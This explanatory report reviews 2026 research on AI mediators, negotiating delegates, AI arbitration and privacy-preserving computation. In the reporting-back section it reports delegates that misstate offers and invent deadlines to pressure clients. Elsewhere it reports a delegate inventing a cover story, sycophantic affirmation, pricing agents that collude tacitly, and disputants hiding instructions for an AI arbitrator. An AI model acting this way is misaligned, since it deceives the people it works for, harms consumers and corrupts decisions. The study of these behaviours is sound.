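The Habermas Machine is now an old system. DeepMind built it on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and collected the data in 2023. Since then, researchers have mostly used general-purpose chatbots with written instructions, and have tried them on disputes in which two sides want things from each other. Tessler and colleagues mention early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to add context to misleading posts.

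In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) ran one of the few live comparisons of AI and human mediators. In the role-played dispute, a customer has bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and says the wrong one arrived. The seller says the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can settle by agreeing on a refund, the two reviews and any apologies. The researchers recruited 164 people to play the seller and had an AI play the buyer, because people often stay too calm to need a mediator. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none.

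Before starting, sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much they cared about each. The buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review online. Suppose a seller puts 20 on refusing the refund and 50 on getting the review removed. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the two sides gain a combined 34 points on these issues. If the seller gives the refund and the buyer removes the review, they gain 107. A good mediator should notice such trades, which are possible when the two sides care about different things.

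The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and there was some evidence that this helped. Where the two sides' priorities differed most, the AI appeared to lead to better deals than the human mediators did, but the evidence for joint gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The sellers' own gains were statistically significant, but the AI buyer's were not.

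The effect on emotion was clearer. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale after the AI mediator spoke. It didn't fall significantly with a human mediator or with none. But another language model scored the messages, and its scores matched human judgments only moderately for anger and hardly at all for sadness and fear.

Calmer arguments do not necessarily lead to settlements. Someone walked away from the negotiation in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With about fifty disputes in each condition, these differences could easily be chance. Both kinds of mediator in the study could also see each side's priorities. Real disputants often hide theirs to get a better deal, which is one of the main obstacles to bargaining.

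### Preparing people to negotiate

AI might be more useful before the parties meet. Mediators often speak to each side beforehand to find out what they want and help them think about the other person's position. But many skip this step. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantial conversation with the parties beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

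One AI system prepares people for mediation one at a time. One part predicts what the person cares about, another holds the conversation, and a third checks each message before it is sent. Afterward, the system writes a report for the human mediator. Researchers tested it on students preparing for a conflict with imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for about ten minutes, and eighteen talked to professional mediators.

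Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI's average error in predicting the students' preferences was about a third smaller than the professionals'. But the AI agreed with the students too much. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Students attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues after talking to the AI, and less after talking to a professional. A mediator who keeps telling people that their demands are reasonable may therefore make a deal harder to reach.

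The checking component missed the problem because each friendly message looked fine on its own. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate disagreed. In a second test, with 22 students, affirmation fell to 17%. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The groups were too small to show whether less flattery caused this. If it did, users may prefer the version that prepares them less well.

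### Testing mediators on simulated people

Human experiments are slow, so some researchers use AI to play the disputants as well. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) assembled 40 conflicts based on real cases, from healthcare disputes to international ones. None had settled in any of three simulated attempts without a mediator. The researchers varied the number of parties and their tactics, emotions, cultural background and history. Eight AI models each mediated every version. Unlike the mediators in the jersey dispute, these models had to work out each party's priorities from the conversation.

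Their main measure asks how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removes. If *S* is the level of agreement at the end, from 0 to 1, the gain is

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{1 - S_{\text{without}}}.$$

If agreement is 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed a third of the gap to full agreement. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap on average. The average across all models was 41% in buying and selling disputes but 17% in conflicts within an organisation. Much of the earlier research used simple buying and selling, so it may have overstated how well AI mediators work. Results were also much worse when the parties were competitive, and fell for every model when both parties were easily upset.

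Intervening quickly did not help much by itself. Two of the models that responded fastest to signs of trouble were among the worst at producing agreement, because they interrupted often and to little effect. Early interventions worked better when the parties were angry, while later ones, when people could benefit from a summary, worked better in disputes with a long history or a third disputant.

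Yun and colleagues left out the most powerful commercial models, so 34% isn't an upper limit on what AI can do. It is also uncertain how well simulated disputants represent real people. Human judges agreed that the simulations became more emotional when instructed to, but that doesn't show that a real employee would accept the same compromise as an AI playing an employee.

### What "superhuman" has meant

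Douglas's list of desirable technologies includes superhuman mediation. The 56% result doesn't establish that it already exists, because the human mediators in that study were ordinary participants. They received instructions and practice, and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay by writing statements that people preferred. The human mediators in the jersey dispute were online workers who had read a page of instructions, and they did no better than having no mediator. These results show that AI can mediate better than an untrained person, which matters for the many disputes where the alternative is no mediator, but they don't show whether it can do better than an experienced mediator.

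Bergen and Kraus did use professionals, but for a ten-minute conversation with one side, and no negotiation followed. They measured how prepared the students felt, and the AI and the professionals scored about the same.

The stakes were also low. Participants discussing the voting age knew that their statement would not change any law, and the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. In the jersey dispute, a good deal earned the seller up to three dollars. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the outcome affected real policy. People have more reason to bluff, and to study how to fool the mediator, when a house or the custody of a child is at stake.

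None of these studies measured whether agreements lasted. The researchers recorded opinions right after the discussion, and the buyer and seller never had to carry out their deal. A professional mediator might care more about whether the parents are still following the schedule next year than about how much they liked its wording. A convincing test would randomly assign real disputes to AI and experienced human mediators, then check months later whether people had kept the agreements they signed.

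Tessler and colleagues put less weight on "potentially 'superhuman' mediation" than on speed, fairness and scale. "Superhuman" fits the speed and scale, since no human could read a thousand opinions and answer within seconds. But the system has been tested only on groups of up to five, and deliberation among thousands raises further problems. On quality, the evidence supports the claim that AI mediates better than a beginner. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so AI may now mediate better than the results show.

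### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine is good at producing consensus but that consensus is the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, explains the objection through Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. People need some agreement before they can have a reasoned argument, but the argument is valuable because they give reasons and make up their own minds.

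Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly complains that the design "relegates humans to a secondary role". Participants write a paragraph, rank some statements and write another paragraph, while the system reconciles their views. Town council members who argued about a new road for three evenings might learn why their neighbours were afraid of traffic, but they could approve a good statement about the road without learning that. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the wider hope that technology will repair democracy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in the computing magazine CACM, is more favourable to the research but also calls for AI to support the human relationships involved.

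Tessler and colleagues reply that people can find common ground without all coming to believe the same thing. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives people a clearer agenda for their next discussion. They also regard the AI's text as a proposal for people to criticise, amend or reject, and suggest that a human facilitator could edit the drafts.

This is a good answer about what such a system could do, but a weaker one about the system they tested. That system was trained to produce statements that people endorsed, and its output typically expressed shared views. A mediator meant to clarify disagreement would need a different measure of success, such as whether each side could afterwards state the other's case accurately.

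How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the mediation. Citizens debating immigration can go on disagreeing, and society may be healthier if they do. But two neighbours who share a fence need to agree on where it goes, so an AI that quickly finds an agreement acceptable to both has done what they wanted.

### Approval and fairness

People can approve of an unfair statement. They may not notice what it leaves out, or they may have expected so little that a small concession pleases them. The 2024 study gives some evidence that approval and fairness differ. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

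The system may also treat participants unequally. The simulated election gives everyone one vote, but the reward model predicts what that vote would be. If its predictions are less accurate for people who write in a dialect or struggle to explain themselves, their votes count for less in practice. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and propose showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and having the system ask a question when it is unsure what someone would prefer.

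The extra weight for minorities after critiques is harder to judge. A weight of 0.36 for 29% of the group looks like a flaw to people who think a fair statement should reflect each view in proportion to its support, and like a merit to those who think it should give more room to people who will otherwise lose the vote. The researchers can measure the weight, but the group using the system, or whoever acts for it, has to decide what it should be.

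### A mediator that writes the text can steer it

Whoever drafts the options influences the outcome, even if everyone votes freely and honestly and the count is correct. In the voting-age example, the compromise B can win only if the system drafts it. Otherwise, A beats C by three votes to two. The Habermas Machine rejected exact repeats but had no mechanism to ensure that its drafts covered the full range of views.

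The drafter also has influence through its wording. After the citizens' assembly, support for making it easier to enter the UK as an asylum seeker had risen from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The shifts might reflect what people conclude when they consider each other's reasons, but they might also reflect bias in the AI's statements.

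Tessler and colleagues tested for such a lean. They found no significant link between receiving more statements on the "agree" side of a group's own opinions and then moving further towards agreeing, or between exposure to majority-leaning statements and movement towards the majority. This is reassuring about crude bias, but the test compares groups with one another, so it could miss a lean that affected every group about equally. It also places each statement on a single line from agree to disagree, so it could miss the influence a drafter has by choosing which considerations to mention.

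Participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but skilful persuasion doesn't have to feel like pressure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These experts were a much tougher comparison than the mediation studies used, so the evidence that AI can beat experts at changing people's minds is stronger than the evidence that it can beat them at helping people agree.

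Those systems were used to persuade people, which isn't an honest mediator's job, but the results show what could happen if the company running a mediator, or one of the parties, had a secret interest in the outcome. A human mediator can be biased too, but usually handles one case at a time. A single AI mediator could tilt thousands of settlements slightly in the same direction, and each pair of disputants would see only their own settlement.

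Zaghouani proposes making the text easier to contest. The system would link each clause to the opinions behind it, then test the link by removing one of those opinions and generating the clause again. If the clause stayed the same, the opinion probably had little influence. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no statement would be final until people had approved it. A separate score would flag important criticisms that the draft had left out, since the links cannot show what is missing.

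Zaghouani offers these ideas as a design for others to test. They would make it easier to catch a mediator that misrepresents what people wrote, but would help less with one that quotes everyone accurately and never drafts the compromise its operator dislikes. Detecting that omission requires comparing the mediator's drafts with those from another system or a human, or proof that the mediator applies the same rule to every party. The parties can also write their own compromise, if the procedure lets them add it to the ballot.

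## AI delegates that bargain, and AI arbitrators that settle disputes

An AI delegate, unlike a mediator, works for only one side, so it can push for what its client wants, but the other side has more reason to be wary of it. Companies already use delegates for deals too small to justify a human negotiator's time. Walmart uses them for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, predicts the largest effects in markets with high stakes, many options and one side that knows more than the other, such as flat rentals. Mistakes also do the most harm in those markets.

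### What the client tells the delegate

Suppose Maria wants to sell her piano. A delegate could handle the sale in five steps:

1. It asks what she wants, such as a quick sale or a good price.
2. She sets limits. It may not go below £300 or promise delivery.
3. It exchanges offers with the buyer's delegate, perhaps through a neutral mediator.
4. It brings back a proposal and explains what she would risk by holding out for more.
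5. She approves the deal, rejects it or sends the delegate back.

In Forethought's sketch of this process, the delegate also consults its client during the talks if it is unsure what she would want on an important point.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested much of this with real belongings. Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The models then acted as the employees' delegates for a week, advertising, haggling and closing deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, though people who work at an AI company and volunteer for an AI experiment are probably easier to satisfy than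 most.

The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and missed some of what the delegates needed to know. One delegate bought its client exactly the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but apparently didn't know that he had no need for a second one. A longer interview might have caught this, but would have taken up some of the time that a delegate is supposed to save. Another delegate invented a story about moving house to explain a slow reply. That did no harm when the deal was a day out with a colleague's dog, but an invented fact in a house sale could leave the client with a lawsuit.

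Limits are easier to enforce when they are numbers. Liang and Xu had language models negotiate supply contracts with each other and found that the weakest models accepted a deal that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. All the models had the formulas to calculate their profit. An ordinary program that calculates the profit and blocks any loss-making deal would solve this problem. It could also protect Maria's £300 minimum, but not her hope that the piano goes to somebody who will play it. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority are also relevant to delegation, because a written limit restrains an agent only if the agent obeys it or something else enforces it.

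Clients can also tell a delegate how to bargain. At Anthropic, some employees asked for hard bargaining and others asked their delegates to be nice to colleagues. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Buyers who wanted it didn't pay less. In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, the patience that the prompt gave each delegate, meaning how little a delay counted against a deal, explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gains.

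In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets better terms. A firm can set its AI delegate's patience in a prompt, whatever its own circumstances, so a firm that urgently needs parts can send a delegate that bargains as if it had all year. This advantage may not last. Liang and Xu told each delegate how patient the other was, but a real opponent would have little reason to believe such a claim if anyone could make it without giving anything up.

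### Exchanging offers

Liang and Xu tested how well AI models bargain, using a problem that economists had already solved. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows what demand to expect from its customers. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly after every offer. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba carried out 9,840 negotiations. The prompts explained the payoffs and probabilities but not the strategy.

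The AI delegates agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, assuming delay doesn't reduce those gains. This doesn't refute Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit, because that limit assumes both sides have private information, and here only the buyer did.

However, they were slow, needing 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If each extra round shrinks the value of a deal by 10%, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of what it was worth in the first. Under the delay penalties that Liang and Xu assumed, the slow bargaining wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu regard this as a stress test, since it is hard to say how much a round of delay lowers the value of a deal between two programs. The loss would be real if a human had to check every offer.

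### Reporting back

Maria can judge a proposal only by what her delegate tells her about it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same negotiations when a delegate could consult its client and when it had only written instructions. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, and another language model played the client.

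In 14.3% of the games with a client present, delegates misled or improperly pressured the person they worked for. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another told its client that the deal would go through unless the client objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Delegates without a client to talk to couldn't do this, but misconduct towards the other side, such as threatening to turn to rival buyers who didn't exist, was possible in both conditions. It roughly doubled when the client was present. It happened even when the client only said things like "I'll leave it to you", and it wasn't associated with better results.

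Payouts to clients who took an active part rose by 13.7% on average, and about half of that gain came from the conversation before the bargaining started. The largest increases were in games about setting a single price or splitting $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Payouts hardly changed in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. The client's presence seems to have made delegates tougher without making them better at finding deals that help both sides. Only one side had a client present, so some of the advantage might disappear if both did.

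A record that the delegate cannot edit, listing all offers, would expose the false $52. It wouldn't help much with false urgency, because a hurried client may not look at it.

### How much control people want to keep

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each, and players could always act without it. The same Google model provided all the help.

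| Kind of help | What the AI does | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Recommends a move, which the player can change | 44% | +0.6 percentage points |
| Coach | Comments on a move the player has drafted | 15% | +2.6 percentage points |
| Delegate | Makes the move itself, with no veto | 19% | +8.4 percentage points |

The other 21% preferred no AI. So people liked the advisor best, while groups apparently traded best with the delegate, but the evidence about trading is weak. The delegate's effect was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison groups also came from an earlier experiment, where they played without AI and captured about 54% of the possible gains.

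Zhu and colleagues think people filter out the AI's best ideas. Players changed 29% of the advisor's recommended offers, shrinking the trade more often than enlarging it, and only 30.5% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. People like even swaps, which look fair but can miss much of the possible gain.

This can't be the whole explanation, because accepted offers made with the advisor's help created almost as much value as the delegate's, and there were about as many of them. The main difference was in offers people made by hand, which were better in the delegate games. Perhaps players learned from the delegate's offers. The more skilful players may also have chosen to play by hand in those games, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Time pressure may have mattered too, since each turn lasted a minute and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which left less time to consider its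 advice.

One proposed compromise lets the delegate's move take effect unless the client vetoes it within a set period. This saves effort only if clients don't feel they must check every move, and it treats silence as consent. It would suit small purchases, such as the bag of nineteen ping-pong balls that one Anthropic delegate bought for $3, better than large ones such as a house.

### When one side has the better delegate

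Anthropic also secretly compared two of its models. Alongside the market that counted, it ran three others with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one pair of sales with the same buyer and seller, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38.

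The people with the weaker delegate didn't notice, and rated their deals as no less fair than people with the stronger one did. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once, 17 preferred the set of deals that Opus had made and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. Someone who never sees the deal a better delegate would have made doesn't know to switch, as people normally do when a product is bad.

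It can be hard to tell which delegate is better. Liang and Xu found that stronger models tended to take more of the gains within one company's range, but this pattern did not hold across companies. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' best models, so a seller who chose it for its results on general ability tests would have chosen badly. If both sides of a market relied on the same model, it could favour all the buyers or all the sellers without anyone intending it.

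Having a delegate can also be a disadvantage if other people know about it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in which at least two of three players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. All the players were human, but each saw the others labelled as human or AI. In mixed groups, those labelled AI earned about 18% less. The others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. It made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person, although the study could not rule out a small effect.

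In *Choose Your Agent*, nobody could tell who was using AI, so delegates might do worse where the law requires them to identify themselves. Such a law would protect people who want to know whether they are dealing with an AI, but the delegate's client would bear any resulting loss. That loss may shrink as delegates become common, because the gap was about half as large in groups where most players carried the AI label.

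### Many delegates in one market

Krier's proposal for bargaining across whole societies requires delegates that can bargain in large groups. The economist Alex Imas and Krishnan tried a simple version for Imas's newsletter. Each AI agent started with one good and aimed to get another. Two agents could easily swap, but with eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Eight agents form 28 possible pairs and twelve form 66, and an agent holding the good you need may have no use for yours.

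Adding a central planner or letting the agents issue IOUs helped only a little. The IOUs never became money, although the models could explain in conversation why money would be useful. When the researchers gave the agents money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers, every trade succeeded. The experiment was small and informal, and its exchange worked perfectly, so it can't show how a real market would perform. But it suggests that clever delegates still need shared institutions, which somebody has to build and run.

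Delegates that meet repeatedly in the same market may also learn to keep prices high. Suppose two petrol stations each earn £1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £1,500 that day, but its rival then matches the cut and both earn £600 a day from then on. After three days, the station that cut its price first has earned £2,700 instead of £3,000. Pricing software can discover this by trial and error. In simulations, such programs often settle on prices above the competitive level, and punish price cuts, without communicating or being told to collude. Experiments with language models have produced similar results. There is also some evidence from Germany, where profit margins in towns with two competing petrol stations rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

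Competition law usually depends on finding an agreement between companies, and here there may not be one. Delegates that can talk to each other could collude more directly. Krier hopes this technology will let residents set a joint price for a factory's pollution, but it could also let ten cement suppliers agree on a joint price for cement.

### Whether AI spreads control or concentrates it

Coase's theory of the firm implies that lower transaction costs should let small firms and individuals do more of what large companies do now. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many of these costs are for labour, such as time spent comparing offers and reading contracts, which AI could greatly reduce. They also expect markets that demand far more of participants to become practical. A housing scheme could ask tenants to rank five hundred flats if their delegates did the ranking. ARIA, a British government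 research agency, imagines many agents that each hold their own user's private information, as an alternative to a single all-knowing AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to favour central control. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that a central planner can never know enough to run an economy, because much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words. For example, a café manager knows things about the neighbourhood's tastes that head office doesn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument because it can turn local knowledge into data that a company can send anywhere, and because it lets head office process far more data than human managers could.

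Their model has *N* local managers, and a headquarters that can process information about *K* of their operations. Coordination from the centre multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, while α is the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. If local knowledge is transferable and the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

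Suppose there are ten cafés whose managers could achieve a fifth of the value alone. If headquarters can keep track of five cafés, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, a factor of about 1.24 is enough. But if managers cannot pass on their knowledge, local ownership is better in the model.

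Some of the evidence predates modern AI. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. Information technology may have contributed, but so could cheap imports, suburban land and the buying power of big chains.

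Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons some decisions may stay local. Machines learn unusual preferences poorly and struggle with rare situations. Signals take time to travel, which matters on Mars and in high-speed trading. The law may require a human to decide, or people may prefer it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy if AI keeps improving.

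The two positions are compatible, because AI may reduce the cost of managing people as well as the cost of trading with them. Coase's theory doesn't predict what happens when both costs fall. Delegates could even promote centralisation. To bargain well for Maria, a delegate needs her lowest price, her deadline and the trade-offs she would accept. If one company runs the delegates of a million people and can read the information they hold, it has the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could gather in one place.

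### Arbitration cheap enough for small disputes

A good delegate can't stop the other side from breaking the deal. Suppose a decorator paints a house for £900, and the owner withholds the last £300 because the finish is poor. Neither will hire a lawyer over £300. The decorator may insist on full payment in advance next time, which some customers will refuse. Cheap arbitration would make it safer for strangers to deal with each other, even if they rarely used it.

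In Forethought's sketch of such a service, the contract names an AI arbitrator, which tells both sides how it interprets the main terms so that they can correct it before any dispute arises. If they later disagree, it gathers messages and payment records, interviews each side and considers the case from several points of view, including how existing law would treat it. It then gives a decision with reasons. A third party can hold the disputed money in escrow until the decision and then pay the winner. Auditors check a sample of cases. Either side can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one for human review, and the courts are the last resort.

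Disputes about the physical world, such as one over a paint job, would be difficult for an AI arbitrator because it can't inspect the wall itself. A photograph may be fake or show a different wall. Forethought suggests starting with disputes that happen entirely online.

Appeals are also hard to price. If the decorator loses and an appeal costs £20, appealing is worthwhile even with a 10% chance of recovering the £300. Most losers would appeal, and arbitration would stop being cheap. If an appeal costs £200, the decorator needs a better than two-thirds chance of winning, and many wrong decisions will stand. Refunding the fee to people who win their appeals would help, though some might still be unable to pay it upfront.

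### An AI arbitrator in use

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The arbitrator handles only two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (American Arbitration Association, 2025, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). According to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, both parties must opt in and the case must have begun after the launch.

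*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes how the system reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. The American Arbitration Association (2025) states in a leaflet about the service that the AI does not decide cases on its own, so despite its name, the system is an assistant to a human arbitrator.

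The leaflet claims savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time, but it appeared before the launch, so those figures can't come from cases the service had completed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026. There are no public results yet to judge it by. The slow start is understandable, since either side can keep the dispute with a human, and a party with a weak case may have no reason to want a faster decision.

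The human review provides a real check if the arbitrator reads every document and reaches a view before opening the AI's draft, but this saves little time. Reading only the draft saves more time, but the arbitrator could easily miss a document that the AI overlooked.

### Consistency and correctness

An AI arbitrator should decide identical disputes the same way. Researchers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better, and have found that some verdicts change when the texts swap places. Models may also favour longer answers, or answers that resemble their own. In arbitration, the outcome could therefore depend on who files first or who writes more. These studies mostly concern the quality of short texts, so they are only indirect evidence about legal disputes, and newer models may do better.

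A developer can test whether irrelevant details sway an arbitrator by giving it the same case again with the parties' names swapped, the documents in a different order or the arguments in plainer language, and counting how often the decision changes. Running the arbitrator several times and taking the majority verdict would remove some random errors. If each run were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote doesn't correct. If an arbitrator always sided with the landlord, for example, repeated runs would all agree and wouldn't reveal the bias.

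### Why binding decisions need more trust

A person who can refuse a bad proposal has some protection against a poor mediator. Suppose a system is so unreliable that its terms are equally likely to leave you £100 better off or £100 worse off than no deal. If it acts as a mediator, and you can tell which terms are bad and refuse them, you gain £50 on average. If it acts as an arbitrator, its terms bind you, so you gain nothing on average and lose £100 half the time.

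The right to refuse a deal protects only people who can tell that it's bad. Anthropic's employees didn't notice when they had the weaker delegate, and a client who hears a false account of the other side's offer can't judge that offer properly. A delegate with the power to sign needs almost as much trust as an arbitrator, because its client finds out about a mistake only after the deal is made.

An arbitrator also has to satisfy the loser, who would reject the decision if they could. Two parents can adopt a mediator's plan because they like it, without caring how the system produced it. A decorator who has lost £300 needs some reason to believe that the owner would also have lost on the same evidence. Losing parties also have a strong motive to cheat, perhaps by hiding instructions to the AI in a document, and a trick that works once may work in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

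Forethought proposes letting an AI arbitrator decide real cases in parallel with a human. Only the human's decision would count, and the human would have to make it without seeing the AI's answer. Comparing their decisions would show how often they disagree, and independent experts could then judge which decisions were right. Nobody would have to accept an AI's ruling, but both sides would still have to let the system read their confidential documents.

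## Showing information without giving it away

Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't tell what it is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure paradox in a 1962 essay on why markets invest too little in invention. The fear of giving too much away can also stop a company from showing its accounts to a possible partner, or a party to a dispute from handing its files to an arbitrator.

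*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose sea clock let sailors work out their longitude. By its account, officials kept changing the conditions for his reward once he had revealed the clock, and he needed forty years and the help of King George III to collect it. Patents and confidentiality agreements are meant to prevent such treatment, but they take effect only after the harm. The inventor has to notice the misuse, prove it and pay for a lawsuit, so many prefer to say nothing. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking investment, which found that many partnerships never formed, possibly because founders feared imitation.

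A human expert could read a seller's secret and give the buyer an opinion, but would remember the secret afterwards. An AI can instead start from a fixed state, read the documents and give a one-word verdict, after which the computer wipes its memory. The buyer learns whether the idea is any good, and the seller still has something to sell. This works only if nobody can look inside the computer during the reading, the verdict reveals nothing else about the secret, and the memory is actually wiped. Neither side can watch this happen, so both need evidence that these conditions were met.

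Structured transparency means designing an information flow so that each party learns only what the purpose requires. Andrew Trask and colleagues, who developed the idea in 2020, divided it into five parts: keeping the inputs private, limiting what the output reveals, checking that the inputs are genuine, checking that the agreed calculation took place, and settling who controls the flow. Most tools handle only some of these parts.

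### Four ways to answer a question about a secret

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Suppose a wedding planner says she can seat thirty guests at three tables without putting any of fifty feuding pairs together. The couple won't pay until they know the plan works, and she won't show it until they pay. They can settle this in rounds:

1. The planner secretly shuffles the names of the tables, so that the group at the red table may become the blue group. She writes each guest's table on a card and seals it in an envelope marked with the guest's name.
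2. The couple choose one feuding pair and open those two envelopes.
3. If the cards name different tables, the planner destroys the other envelopes and starts again with a new shuffle.

If the plan puts even one feuding pair together, the couple have at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding out in each round. The chance that a bad plan goes undetected for 500 rounds is at most 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. In each round of a good plan, the couple see only two different table names, picked at random, so they learn nothing about who sits with whom. Computers replace the envelopes with coded messages that hide a value and stop the sender from changing it later. The planner enters her secret plan, and the couple get a yes or a no. They don't have to trust the planner, but they do have to trust the mathematics and the software.

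**Secure multi-party computation** lets several people calculate a result from their secrets without revealing those secrets to anyone. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Amir, who earns £30,000, might keep £52,000 and send out £9,000 and −£31,000. Everyone then adds up their three numbers and announces the total. The three totals add up to the combined salaries, so dividing by three gives the average without anyone seeing another person's salary. The colleagues have to trust each other to follow the steps, and some versions also require that participants don't secretly pool what they receive.

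A **secure enclave** is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program on data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Any number of people can send it encrypted data, and it releases only what the program allows. Before sending anything, they ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that a particular program is running. The attestation identifies the program by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Each request includes a new random number that the signed reply must repeat, so a dishonest owner can't reuse an old reply.

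Users of an enclave have to trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine. They also have to trust the program, because an attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is well designed. If the program is designed to delete its data, the attestation is also evidence that the data was deleted. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) gives the example of a borrower who shows a lender her financial history and knows that it is deleted after the decision.

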